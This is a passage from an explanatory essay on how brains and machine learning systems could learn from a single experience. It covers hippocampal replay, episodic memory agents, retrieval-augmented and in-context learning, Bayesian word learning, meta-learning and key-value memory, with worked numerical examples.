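During the experience, connections between the active cells in the hippocampus get stronger. When the animal later sees the watering hole, the cells for that part of the experience reactivate the rest, including those for the lion. This process, called pattern completion, lets the animal use a single experience the next day. However, because the hippocampus separates similar experiences, it ignores what they have in common. It also has limited capacity, so it couldn't replace the neocortex.

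The third process is replay, in which the hippocampus reactivates stored experiences during rest and sleep, mixed with others. This gives the neocortex the interleaved practice that worked in the penguin example. In rodents, replay runs about twenty times faster than the original events, so one event can be repeated many times in a single sleep. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that replay also corrects for how often things happen. An animal may meet a lion once and a zebra a thousand times, and extra replay of the lion would help the neocortex learn about it despite its rarity.

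Even with replay, much of an experience may never reach the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues describe a race between the fading of the hippocampal record and the slow learning it drives. The neocortex easily learns what fits existing knowledge before the record fades, but it often fails to learn arbitrary details in time. Ana's neocortex would soon learn that some lifts need a visitor's tag, because this resembles much that she knows about office buildings, but her hippocampal record of the word "tarn" could fade first. The 2016 update also accepts evidence that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information is consistent with what it already holds. This concedes that the speed of learning depends on prior knowledge as well as on which system does the storing.

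It may also be a mistake to consolidate everything. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, propose a rule for choosing. Every experience calls for a certain pattern of changes to the connections, $w^*$. The short-term system always makes its changes. The long-term system makes its own only if the short-term system already recalls the pattern well enough:

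$$r = w_{\text{short}} \cdot w^{*} \ge \theta$$

Here $w_{\text{short}}$ stands for the current short-term connections and $\theta$ is a threshold. The first time something happens, $r$ is close to zero and the long-term system stays as it is. If the same thing happens again before the short-term trace has faded, $r$ is high and the long-term system changes. Suppose that 1 per cent of experiences reflect something reliable, and that the threshold lets through 10 per cent of those but only 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 experiences, about 100 reliable and 99 unreliable ones would pass, so about half of what the long-term system learns from would be reliable, instead of 1 per cent. The other 900 reliable experiences would leave no long-term trace, but this matters little if they keep recurring.

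In most versions of the theory, the fast store trains the slow one. In Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's model, as a reviewer pointed out, it only selects what the slow store learns. The model's rule is a problem for one-trial learning because, in its basic form, something that happens once never enters long-term memory. Fruit flies seem to learn smells this way, consolidating repeated pairings but not single ones. But the rule would also keep a single encounter with a lion at a watering hole out of long-term memory, so repetition can't be the whole answer.

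### Machines that replay their experience

Engineers adopted replay first. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. After each move it saved the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a buffer that held the last million moves. It then trained on random samples from the buffer, and this mixing was critical for stable learning.

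A DQN stores an experience at once, but it chooses its moves from its weights alone, so a lucky discovery doesn't affect its play until many gradient steps have adjusted those weights. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that a DQN needed over 200 hours of play to reach the scores that a person reaches in two.

A large buffer of exact recordings isn't very brain-like either. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a modern Hopfield network, a memory that settles from any starting point into one of its stored patterns. A second network, standing in for the neocortex, learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. It trained in stages, with two new digits in each (0 and 1, then the next pair, and so on). Between stages, the Hopfield network stored compressed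 versions of a small sample of the images. During the next stage, it settled from random noise into old patterns, and the second network trained on equal numbers of these and the new digits.

A separate classifier correctly recognised 89.7 per cent of the redrawn digits, against 67.8 per cent without replay and 95.6 per cent for a network trained on all ten digits together. Replay therefore reversed most of the loss caused by interference, though on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The network also went through each set of images ten times, so the test measured how well it kept old knowledge, not whether it could learn from one trial. In this model, the slow network was the better of the two at completing damaged patterns, a job that Kumaran and colleagues assign to the hippocampus.

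### Machines that act on a single stored experience

Pritzel and colleagues wanted an agent that could act on an experience straight away. Their Neural Episodic Control keeps a separate key-value memory for each possible action. A network turns the screen into a list of numbers $h$, which serves as the key. The value is an estimate of how much reward followed when the agent took that action in that situation. To write a new experience, the agent appends the pair $(h, Q^{(N)})$, where

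$$Q^{(N)} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_N + \gamma^N Q_{\text{end}}$$

The terms with $r$ add up the rewards over the next $N$ steps (here 100), with later rewards counting slightly less because $\gamma$ is 0.99. $Q_{\text{end}}$ is the memory's highest estimate for any action in the situation that the agent has reached by then. If the same key is already there, the agent moves the old value most of the way or part of the way to the new one:

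$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(Q^{(N)} - Q_i)$$

The rate $\alpha$ can be high, because changing one entry doesn't disturb the others. To read, the agent finds the 50 stored keys $h_i$ closest to the current one and averages their values $v_i$, giving closer keys more weight:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i k(h,h_i)\,v_i}{\sum_i k(h,h_i)} \qquad\qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}$$

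Suppose the agent has jumped twice before. It got a reward of 10 in a situation at a squared distance of 0.1 from the present one, and a reward of 2 in a situation at a squared distance of 0.4. The first reward gets about 80 per cent of the weight and the second about 20 per cent, so the estimate for jumping is about 8.4. The agent compares this with its estimates for other actions and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

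The test covered 57 Atari games. The scores below are medians, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. Prioritised replay is a version of DQN that practises more on surprising moves.

| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million (about 5 hours) | 16.7 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| 10 million (about 46 hours) | 54.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
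| 40 million (185 hours) | 83.3 | 52.7 | 89.0 |

The fast memory gave a large early lead, but the best purely weight-based learner eventually overtook it. Complementary learning systems theory would lead us to expect both results. The results are old, and five hours is a lot of play to reach 16.7 per cent of a human score. But they isolate the effect of the memory well, because the network that processes the screen has the same design as DQN's.

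Neural Episodic Control writes everything to its memory. The memory-augmented network of Adam Santoro and colleagues, which learned to label new handwritten characters after one example, had a rule for where to write. It put each new item either in the row of the table it had used least or in the one it had just used, so old records it still needed were fairly safe. Through long training, it learned what to write there. Pritzel and colleagues, who built Neural Episodic Control, avoided having the network learn what to write because that can take a long time, and they didn't wipe the memory after each round.

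Later designs attached a fast store to a language model. In Larimar, which Payel Das and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2024, an encoder turns a new fact into a vector. Larimar writes the vector into a small table of numbers by solving an equation, without gradient steps, and uses what it reads from the table to steer the language model's output. This lets a user correct a fact in a single step without retraining the model. Larimar stores the fact in a different place than the network's weights and writes it by a different rule, but the storage is still distributed because each item is spread over many rows of the table.

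Retrieval-augmented generation, from 2020, is simpler and much more common. The system cuts documents into passages and computes a vector for each. It does the same for each question, then finds the passages with the closest vectors and puts their text into the model's context. Dorovatas and colleagues object that the method is sensitive to how a question is worded, retrieves irrelevant passages, and cannot deliberately forget outdated information. It also implements only half of the theory, because the system never uses what it stores to train the model's weights, so after a thousand questions about lifts the model understands lifts no better than before.

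### Proposals from 2026

Dorovatas and colleagues propose an agent with a core model, a working memory (roughly the context) and a long-term memory. While the agent is busy, it retrieves old records into working memory and writes new ones. When it is idle and has accumulated enough records, it replays them to train the core model, then compresses or deletes those it no longer needs. This training aims to improve general skills, while individual facts can stay in long-term memory. Because the weights change rarely, the model has fewer chances to lose old knowledge. This position paper reports no experiments and leaves open what the agent should store.

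Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built and tested a small system of this type that stores only what is surprising. A fixed, pretrained image network turns each picture into a vector, and a small predictor tries to reconstruct that vector from a partly hidden version of the picture. The predictor's error is low for familiar kinds of object and high for new ones, and the system stores the vector only when the error exceeds a threshold. From time to time it "sleeps", meaning it trains a simple classifier on the stored vectors.

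Mouchon presented 1,000 kinds of object in 50 groups of 20 and then tested the five oldest groups. With the image network DINOv2, the classifier got 65.8 per cent of these right when it trained on each new group in turn without replay, 83.5 per cent with replay of the whole store, and 84.4 per cent when it trained on everything together. With I-JEPA, an image network whose vectors separate the objects less cleanly, the figures were 25.9, 77.2 and 78.5 per cent. Replaying only the last five groups gave worse results than no replay, 41.2 per cent with DINOv2 and zero with I-JEPA, so a consolidation schedule that rehearses recent events and neglects old ones can do harm.

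All of these figures come from single runs, but most of the differences are probably too large to be due to chance. A more important limitation is that the image network never changed. The experiment shows that replay protects a thin layer on top of a fixed network, which is much easier than protecting a whole language model while its weights are being trained.

### Whether retrieval helps with rare words

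If the theory applies to language models, a fast store should help most with inputs that were rare in training. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) tested this with rare words. Language models are worse at grammar when a sentence contains uncommon words, even if the grammatical rule is the same.

Liu and Kim used a nearest-neighbour language model. For every word in a collection of text, it stores the network's internal vector for the preceding words as a key and the word that came next as the value. To predict a word, it finds the stored keys closest to the current vector and lets the words that followed them vote, with closer ones counting more. It then mixes the result with the ordinary prediction:

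$$p = 0.25\, p_{\text{neighbours}} + 0.75\, p_{\text{weights}}$$

If the weights give "tarn" a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.8, the mixture gives it about 0.2.

Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model was correct if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage correct for GPT-2 XL, the larger of the two models, using 16 neighbours.

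| Grammatical point | Common words, without retrieval | Common words, with retrieval | Rare words, without retrieval | Rare words, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement of subject and verb | 96 | 95 | 71 | 83 |
| Questions with "who", "what" and so on | 93 | 93 | 69 | 74 |
| Relative clauses | 89 | 95 | 41 | 70 |

Retrieval helped rare words much more than common ones, as the theory predicts, but a gap remained in every case. A smaller model trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear showed the same pattern. These results seem to conflict with *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025), which found that the same method doesn't improve the prediction of rare words and mainly benefits common ones. But Nishida and colleagues measured whether the model could predict the rare word itself, while Liu and Kim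 measured whether it could handle the grammar of a sentence that contained one.

The details weaken the result as evidence for one-trial memory. Most of the benefit came from retrieved examples with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Examples that were similar only in meaning mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. For rare words, retrieving 16 neighbours always worked better than retrieving one. So the store seems to have helped by supplying several parallel cases rather than by recalling the model's one encounter with the word. Both models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and a stronger network might need less help from the store or make better use of it.

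### Choosing what to write and what to retrieve

A sceptic could say that adding a fast memory only moves the difficulty. The system still has to choose what to write and find the right record at the right moment, and these choices may need the intelligence that the memory was supposed to make possible.

Two experiments suggest that a fast memory can work without a rule for selecting what to store, though such a rule would save space. Pritzel and colleagues' agent stored every experience, dropped the records that had gone longest without being retrieved, and learned faster than its rivals. In Mouchon's experiment, storing only surprising pictures halved the size of the memory but left accuracy about the same (84.2 per cent, against 83.7 for storing everything). An agent that records video all day would run out of space sooner, so it would have more need of a selective rule, but the problem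 still seems to be one of storage space.

Recording everything also has the advantage of postponing the decision about what matters. A gradient step requires an immediate choice of which prediction to strengthen, whereas a record such as the jay's can help answer a question that nobody had thought of when it was stored. Experiments on latent learning suggest the same advantage.

The sceptic has a point about retrieval. Part of the difficulty is knowing when to search the store. A system can search before every answer, which takes time and brings in irrelevant material, or only when the model is unsure. But a model's confidence can be a poor guide. Mouchon taught a set of concepts to a system that combines a store with a vision-language model, then asked about these and about others the system had never met. Given one concept of each sort, a separate detector could tell which was new 97 per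 cent of the time. Judging by the model's stated confidence gave the right answer 62 per cent of the time, and judging by the probability it gave to the answer "yes, I know" did so only 29 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The detector had an advantage because it compared each question with the contents of the store, which is a good reason to use the search itself to find out whether the store holds anything relevant.

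The other part is knowing what counts as similar. Every system described here searches by comparing vectors, and slowly trained weights produce those vectors. When the courier asks for the fourth floor, the system retrieves the note about the tarn only if the network has learned to represent his request and the colleague's remark as related. Mouchon's results depended heavily on which network produced the vectors. Given one example each of five new kinds of object, the same store identified further pictures correctly 91.6 per cent of the time with vectors from DINOv2 and 74.1 per cent with vectors from I-JEPA.

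## The view that prior knowledge, not memory, makes one trial enough

In Mouchon's experiment, a better image network let the system learn much more from a single example, although the memory store stayed the same. Some researchers think that most of the gap between people and machines likewise comes from prior knowledge. In their view, a learner who already knows most of what matters needs an example only to determine the rest, so how the example is stored matters little.

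*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case for this view. It compares people with DeepMind's DQN on Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The DQN practised for about 924 hours. Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the paper's four co-authors, each watched an expert on YouTube for about two minutes, then scored 7,810 and 6,710 points within 20 minutes of play. The human expert in DeepMind's study averaged 4,335.

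They could do this because they already knew that the screen shows objects and that a game has a goal. A person who sees the expert steer around the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life in the game. Lake and colleagues attribute such inferences to an early understanding of physics and of other minds, and to a habit of building causal models from reusable parts. They take no position on how much of this is innate.

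A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of related experience to a new game and the DQN brings none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point: people never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success". But they doubted that more training alone would give networks the same advantage. One network that had first learned 13 other Atari games could reach a score in one or two million frames that might otherwise have taken four or five million, but this is still hours of play, compared with minutes for a person.

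### How one to three examples pick out a meaning

Word learning lets us put numbers on what prior knowledge contributes. Suppose somebody points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or the front halves of dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that the learner weighs such hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

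$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the meaning and $X$ is the set of examples. The prior $p(h)$ is how plausible the meaning was before any example, and $p(X \mid h)$ is how probable the examples would be if $h$ were right. If the examples are random picks from everything the word covers, then

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

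for $n$ examples that all fit $h$, and zero if any of them doesn't. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant any dog.

Take a toy world of 200 animals, of which 40 are dogs and 10 of those are Dalmatians:

| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After three dogs of different breeds |
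| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatians | 10 | 5% | 22% | 83% | 0% |
| Dogs | 40 | 65% | 71% | 17% | 99.6% |
| Animals | 200 | 30% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

For "dogs" after one example, the prior times the likelihood is 0.65 × 1/40 = 0.01625. The other two products are 0.005 and 0.0015, so "dogs" accounts for 71 per cent of the total. A poodle is a fep if the word means either dogs or animals. The probability that it means one of these is 78 per cent after one Dalmatian and 17 per cent after three.

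Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles with made-up names, and asked them to pick out others with the same name from 24 objects. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, people chose other members of the same everyday category, such as other breeds of dog, 76 per cent of the time. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, that fell to 16 per cent. The drop is evidence that people do more than cross out impossible meanings, because the second and third Dalmatians rule out nothing that the first didn't. The close agreement with the table isn't evidence, because the table's priors are invented and the match would be worse with different ones.

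The prior is indispensable here because, if a learner considered every possible set of objects equally plausible, the size principle would always favour the smallest set that contains the examples. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", the learner would conclude that the word meant only that dog. No improvement in memory would help such a learner generalise, and I think this is the hardest part of the view to dispute.

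### Learning a written character from one picture

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied the same reasoning to pictures in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and built a model called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents each character as a small program for drawing it.

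A program lists the strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones. The program for a capital T might draw a short horizontal line, then start halfway along it and draw downwards. Running the program with some random wobble, scaling and shifting gives a different T each time. BPL learns from 30 of the alphabets which movements are common, which tend to follow each other, and how much two drawings of the same character usually differ.

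To learn a new character from one picture, BPL works backwards. A fast procedure proposes many ways in which a pen could have produced the ink. BPL scores each by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\psi)\,P(\theta \mid \psi)\,P(I \mid \theta)$$

The first is how plausible the program $\psi$ is as a character, the second is how probable this particular drawing $\theta$ is given the program, and the third is how well the drawing accounts for the image $I$. BPL then adjusts the most promising candidates and keeps the best five. To judge whether a second picture shows the same character, it refits those programs to the new picture and calculates how probable the picture is under them.

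In the main test, the learner saw one picture of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. The table gives the percentage of errors. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two different sets of five alphabets.

| Learner | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.5 | |
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| BPL without its learned knowledge of how drawings vary | 11.0 | |
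| BPL limited to a single stroke | 14.0 | |
| Siamese network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0 | |
| Standard image network | 13.5 | 24.0 and 22.3 |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8 | |
| Guessing | 95 | |

Removing either kind of knowledge from BPL at least tripled its errors, though its storage stayed the same. The comparison with the networks is less controlled, because BPL also learned from recordings of the pen movements, while the networks had only the images.

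Networks soon improved, partly because researchers made the test easier. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of results and found that many studies mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and enlarged the training set with rotated copies. The prototypical network, a popular design, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent on the easier test. On the original test its error rate was 13.7 per cent, rising to about 30 per cent when it was trained on only five alphabets. BPL could also draw new examples that judges could barely tell from human ones, and invent new characters. No one had yet attempted all five Omniglot tasks with a neural network. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) later addressed four of them with a hybrid model that puts neural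 networks inside a drawing program.

The gap in classification has since closed. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network to compare two images part by part, using attention. Trained without rotated copies of the images, it had an error rate of 2.5 per cent on the original test, lower than people or BPL. The error rate was 21 per cent when it was trained on only five alphabets, but adding rotated copies reduced that to about 5 per cent. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect on it.

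The prototypical network and Polis and Ilin's network both keep the example and compare new pictures with it. The large drop in errors came from a better comparison, as the prior-knowledge view predicts. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a possible counterexample, a model that classifies and draws characters without any background training. The paper calls the model's classification good but not excellent, and the model's designers still had to choose how it represents shapes, which is also a form of prior knowledge.

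### How a learner can acquire the knowledge

Lake, Ullman and colleagues credit the term "learning to learn" to the psychologist Harry Harlow, who studied it in monkeys in 1949. Harlow showed each monkey two objects, one of which always had food under it. After several tries, he started a new problem with two new objects. At first the monkeys improved slowly within each problem. After about 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second try well over 90 per cent of the time. They had learned to stay with the first object they tried if it had food under it and to switch if it didn't, so one try was enough to work out where the food was.

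Machine learning has several versions of this, known as meta-learning. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary gradient steps are enough. It has an inner update and an outer one:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i')$$

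The inner update starts from the shared weights $\theta$ and trains on the few examples of task $i$ to produce the weights $\theta_i'$. The outer update tests $\theta_i'$ on other examples of the same task, then changes the starting weights $\theta$ so that the inner update would have worked better. The learning rates are $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Its output is $a \times b$, and each task is to output some number $c$ after one example. Let $b$ start at 0, with an inner learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. One inner step changes $b$ to $0.01ac$ and doesn't change $a$, so the output becomes $0.01a^2c$. If $a$ is 1, the output moves a hundredth of the way to the target. If $a$ is 10, it reaches the target exactly, whatever $c$ is. Over many tasks with equal numbers of positive and negative targets, the outer update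 pushes $a$ towards 10. The network then learns each task in one trial, although its structure and inner learning rule haven't changed.

Prototypical networks don't change their weights for a new task. They turn each image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and represent each class $k$ by the average vector of its examples, $c_k$. With one example per class, the average is just that example's vector. The probability that a new image belongs to class $k$ depends on its squared distance from each average:

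$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

With two classes at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 88 per cent. Training uses thousands of small one-example tests to adjust $f$ until it places drawings of the same character close together. Matching networks, a slightly earlier design, weight each stored example's label by its similarity to the new drawing. With one example per class, the two designs differ only in how they measure distance, as Lake and colleagues point out in their 2019 progress report.

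Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that networks often failed at such skills because training gave them no incentive to learn the skills or no chance to practise them. Language models get some of both from predicting very varied text, which helps explain how they can pick up a task from a few examples in their context. This is a more hopeful assessment of training than the one Lake co-wrote in 2016.

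### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report what looks like learning from one example. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent. Training it instead on 1,209 problems, including that one, raised the score to 75.2 per cent.

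Training on one problem still involved many trials, however. At every step the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem, and training made the better-than-average answers more probable. Training on the sail problem gave its best result after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts.

Nor did the model have much to learn from the problem. Before training, it could already do all the steps except the last, a cube root, and gave 12.7 (the correct answer, rounded) in 57.8 per cent of its attempts. It got the training problem right almost every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems went on rising long after that. Wang and colleagues also changed what the training rewarded:

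| What the training rewarded | MATH500 score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 36.0 |
| The answer 12.8, as given in the data set | 74.8 |
| The answer 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4 |
| The answer 4, which is wrong but which the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| The answer 929725, which the model practically never gives | 64.4 |
| Varied output only, with no reward for any answer | 63.4 |

The model could therefore gain about 27 of the 39 points without any information about the right answer. Part of this gain came from fixing the format of its answers. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never stated a final answer, and almost any training fixed this. The remaining 11 points or so did depend on rewarding good answers, and Wang and colleagues found that the sail problem improved the model beyond fixing its format. Still, training most likely made the model more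 reliable at using methods it already had. The same problem raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had different earlier training, only from 40.8 to 45.8.

Later work mostly supports this view. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even random rewards greatly improved a larger Qwen model's performance in mathematics but did little for Llama models. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. The problem could hardly have taught the model biology, and the paper describes the sample as one that "elicits" reasoning. The result is good evidence that a model's existing knowledge determines how much it gains from an example, but it is very little evidence about how a network could learn a new fact.

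### Facts that no prior can supply

Prior knowledge can tell you what form an answer will take without telling you the answer. Lake, Ullman and colleagues use the example of Abraham Lincoln's year of birth to show how knowledge guides a search. You can reject "20 inches" without knowing the year, but knowing that the answer is a year doesn't tell you which one.

An example has to supply $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the learner already gave to the truth. If all you know is that Lincoln was born in some year between 1 and 2000, learning that it was 1809 gives you about 11 bits. If you know enough history to narrow it down to 32 equally likely years, it gives you 5. More knowledge would reduce the number of bits further, but it reaches zero only if you already knew the year. You have to store the bits you get from the trial somewhere if you want to answer the question tomorrow.

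Ana is in the same position. Her knowledge of offices lets her recognise a blue tarn and see why a courier would need one, but she could not have worked out from it that the thing is called a tarn. Five bits, or even fifty, take little capacity to store. The difficulty is storing them after one hearing, keeping them overnight and finding them again without disturbing what she already knew.

The evidence for the prior-knowledge view mostly doesn't address how a network can keep what it has learned while learning something new. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study used each new word right after learning it. BPL stores its programs as ordinary data in a computer, which is the kind of addressable memory that Gallistel says a brain must have, and a prototypical network stores a list of vectors. MAML does write what it learns into its weights, but it goes back to the starting weights before the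 next task, so it never has to retain one task while learning another. Xu and Tenenbaum mention that some older network models of word learning forgot quickly learned words because of interference.

Defenders could reply that a learner can also learn how to store things. Irie and Lake list catastrophic forgetting among the problems meta-learning has helped with, and the memory-augmented network of Santoro and colleagues learned through practice what to write in its table. But that network still needed the table, because practice can teach a system to use a memory well only if the system has somewhere to store a new name after hearing it once.

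## The view that a network's context already serves as its fast memory

Santoro and colleagues had to attach a table to their network so that it could store a new label after one example. A transformer's context already does this. The model stores the colleague's remark about the tarn after reading it once, and because the weights don't change, the remark can't damage anything the model had already learned. Of the five abilities, only keeping the fact is plainly missing. On this view, the remaining work is to make this fast memory longer and manage it better.

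Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for this view in early 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He placed the training of a model somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He said a million tokens "can be days of human learning". He thought that broad training and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get a large part of the way. In programming, for example, a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model reads the code into its context and starts work. But he said Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he thought this had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

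*When Memories Get Good* holds that context plus saved memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, even without a theoretical breakthrough. The research institute Epoch AI, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, describes very long contexts as a way to tackle continual learning, and notes that Karpathy had sketched how this might work. Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path of progress.

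### How attention stores and finds an item

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind this kind of memory. A key-value memory stores each item's content as a value, along with a key used to find it. Keeping the two separate is useful because keys need to differ from one another and values need to be accurate.

The simplest version holds everything in one table of numbers, $M$, which starts at zero. To write an item, the memory adds the outer product of its key $k$ and its value $v$:

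$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} + k^{\top} v$$

The outer product is a table that contains every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. To read, the memory multiplies a query $q$ by the table. Because $M$ is a sum over all the items, we can write the result in two ways:

$$\hat{v} = qM = \sum_n (q \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

The second form shows that reading returns a weighted sum of all the stored values. Each value's weight, called its attention weight, is proportional to the match between its key and the query. Writing each item takes one step, with no practice.

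The two lifts that caused trouble for the two-weight unit also cause trouble here. The ordinary lift has the key (1, 0) and the value 1, for "pressing the button works", and the east lift has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value 0. When the memory is queried with the east lift's key, the match with the ordinary lift is 0.8 and the match with the east lift itself is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The memory returns 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8, but the right answer is 0.

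A transformer avoids most of this error by passing the matches through a function called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them and makes them add up to 1:

$$a_n = \frac{e^{\,s\,(q \cdot k_n)}}{\sum_m e^{\,s\,(q \cdot k_m)}} \qquad\qquad \hat{v} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Here the scale $s$ sets how strongly softmax favours the best match. With $s = 10$, the ordinary lift's share is $e^8/(e^8+e^{10})$, so the memory returns about 0.12 for the east lift. It returns about 0.88 for the ordinary lift. Both answers are roughly right after one write each, whereas the two-weight unit needed many rounds of practice to get both lifts right.

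A larger scale would bring the answers closer still to 0 and 1. But with a very large scale the memory returns only the nearest item, so a slight error in the query can switch the answer from one lift to the other. Gershman and colleagues describe the design of a memory as a balance between separating similar items and tolerating noise. Softmax also requires separate records of the keys and values, because it can't be computed from the table $M$ alone, so the memory grows with every item. Without softmax, $M$ stays the same size however many items are added, which is the idea behind fast weights.

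In a transformer, the keys, values and queries all come from the same vectors. The network multiplies the vector $x$ for each token by three matrices of weights:

$$k = xW_k \qquad v = xW_v \qquad q = xW_q$$

Training sets these matrices slowly, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ determine which queries match which keys. Retrieval from the context therefore depends on earlier slow learning, just as retrieval from an external store does.

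### Trained weights as a memory of errors

This makes context look like a different kind of memory from the weights. An old theorem suggests that the two have more in common. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to work from 1964 on one of the earliest neural networks, the perceptron. The theorem is about linear layers, the parts of a network that multiply an input by a matrix of weights. Every gradient step on such a layer adds the outer product of the input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$, which is the change in the layer's output that would reduce the error, multiplied by the learning rate. After $T$ training inputs, the weights are the starting weights $W_0$ plus all these products:

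$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{\top} e_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad xW = xW_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x \cdot x_t)\, e_t$$

The last term equals the output of a key-value memory whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the errors. A linear layer trained by gradient descent is therefore equivalent to a memory of everything it was trained on.

We can check this against the two-weight unit. It started with the weights (1, 0), and one full-sized correction for the east lift changed them to (0.36, −0.48). In the memory form, the starting weights stay the same and the correction becomes a record with the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value −0.8. For an ordinary lift, the starting weights give 1 and the match with the record is 0.8, so the output is 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36, the same as with the corrected weights. The output for ordinary lifts got worse because their input also retrieves the east lift's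 correction.

Irie and colleagues remark that in this form nothing is forgotten, because all the records remain and only retrieval can fail. Gershman and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones with about 99 per cent accuracy. After they trained it to tell T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9 per cent. When they amplified the records from the digit training, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

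If the weights and the context are both key-value memories, it is harder to claim that they differ in kind. Both compare the present input with past ones and return a weighted sum. But the theorem leaves out three differences that matter for learning from one trial.

First, the weights hold only the total of the training updates. Many different training histories would lead to the weights (0.36, −0.48), which was Gallistel's complaint about connection strengths. To amplify the digit records, Gershman and his colleagues needed a list of every training input and error, which a normal network doesn't keep and which would be impractically long for a large model. Second, the weights are read linearly, which gave 0.8 for the east lift, rather than through softmax, which gave 0.12. Third, the values in the weights are errors, not contents. If a detail of an experience had no effect on the network's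 errors at the time, training leaves little trace of it, whereas the context still holds the text that contained it.

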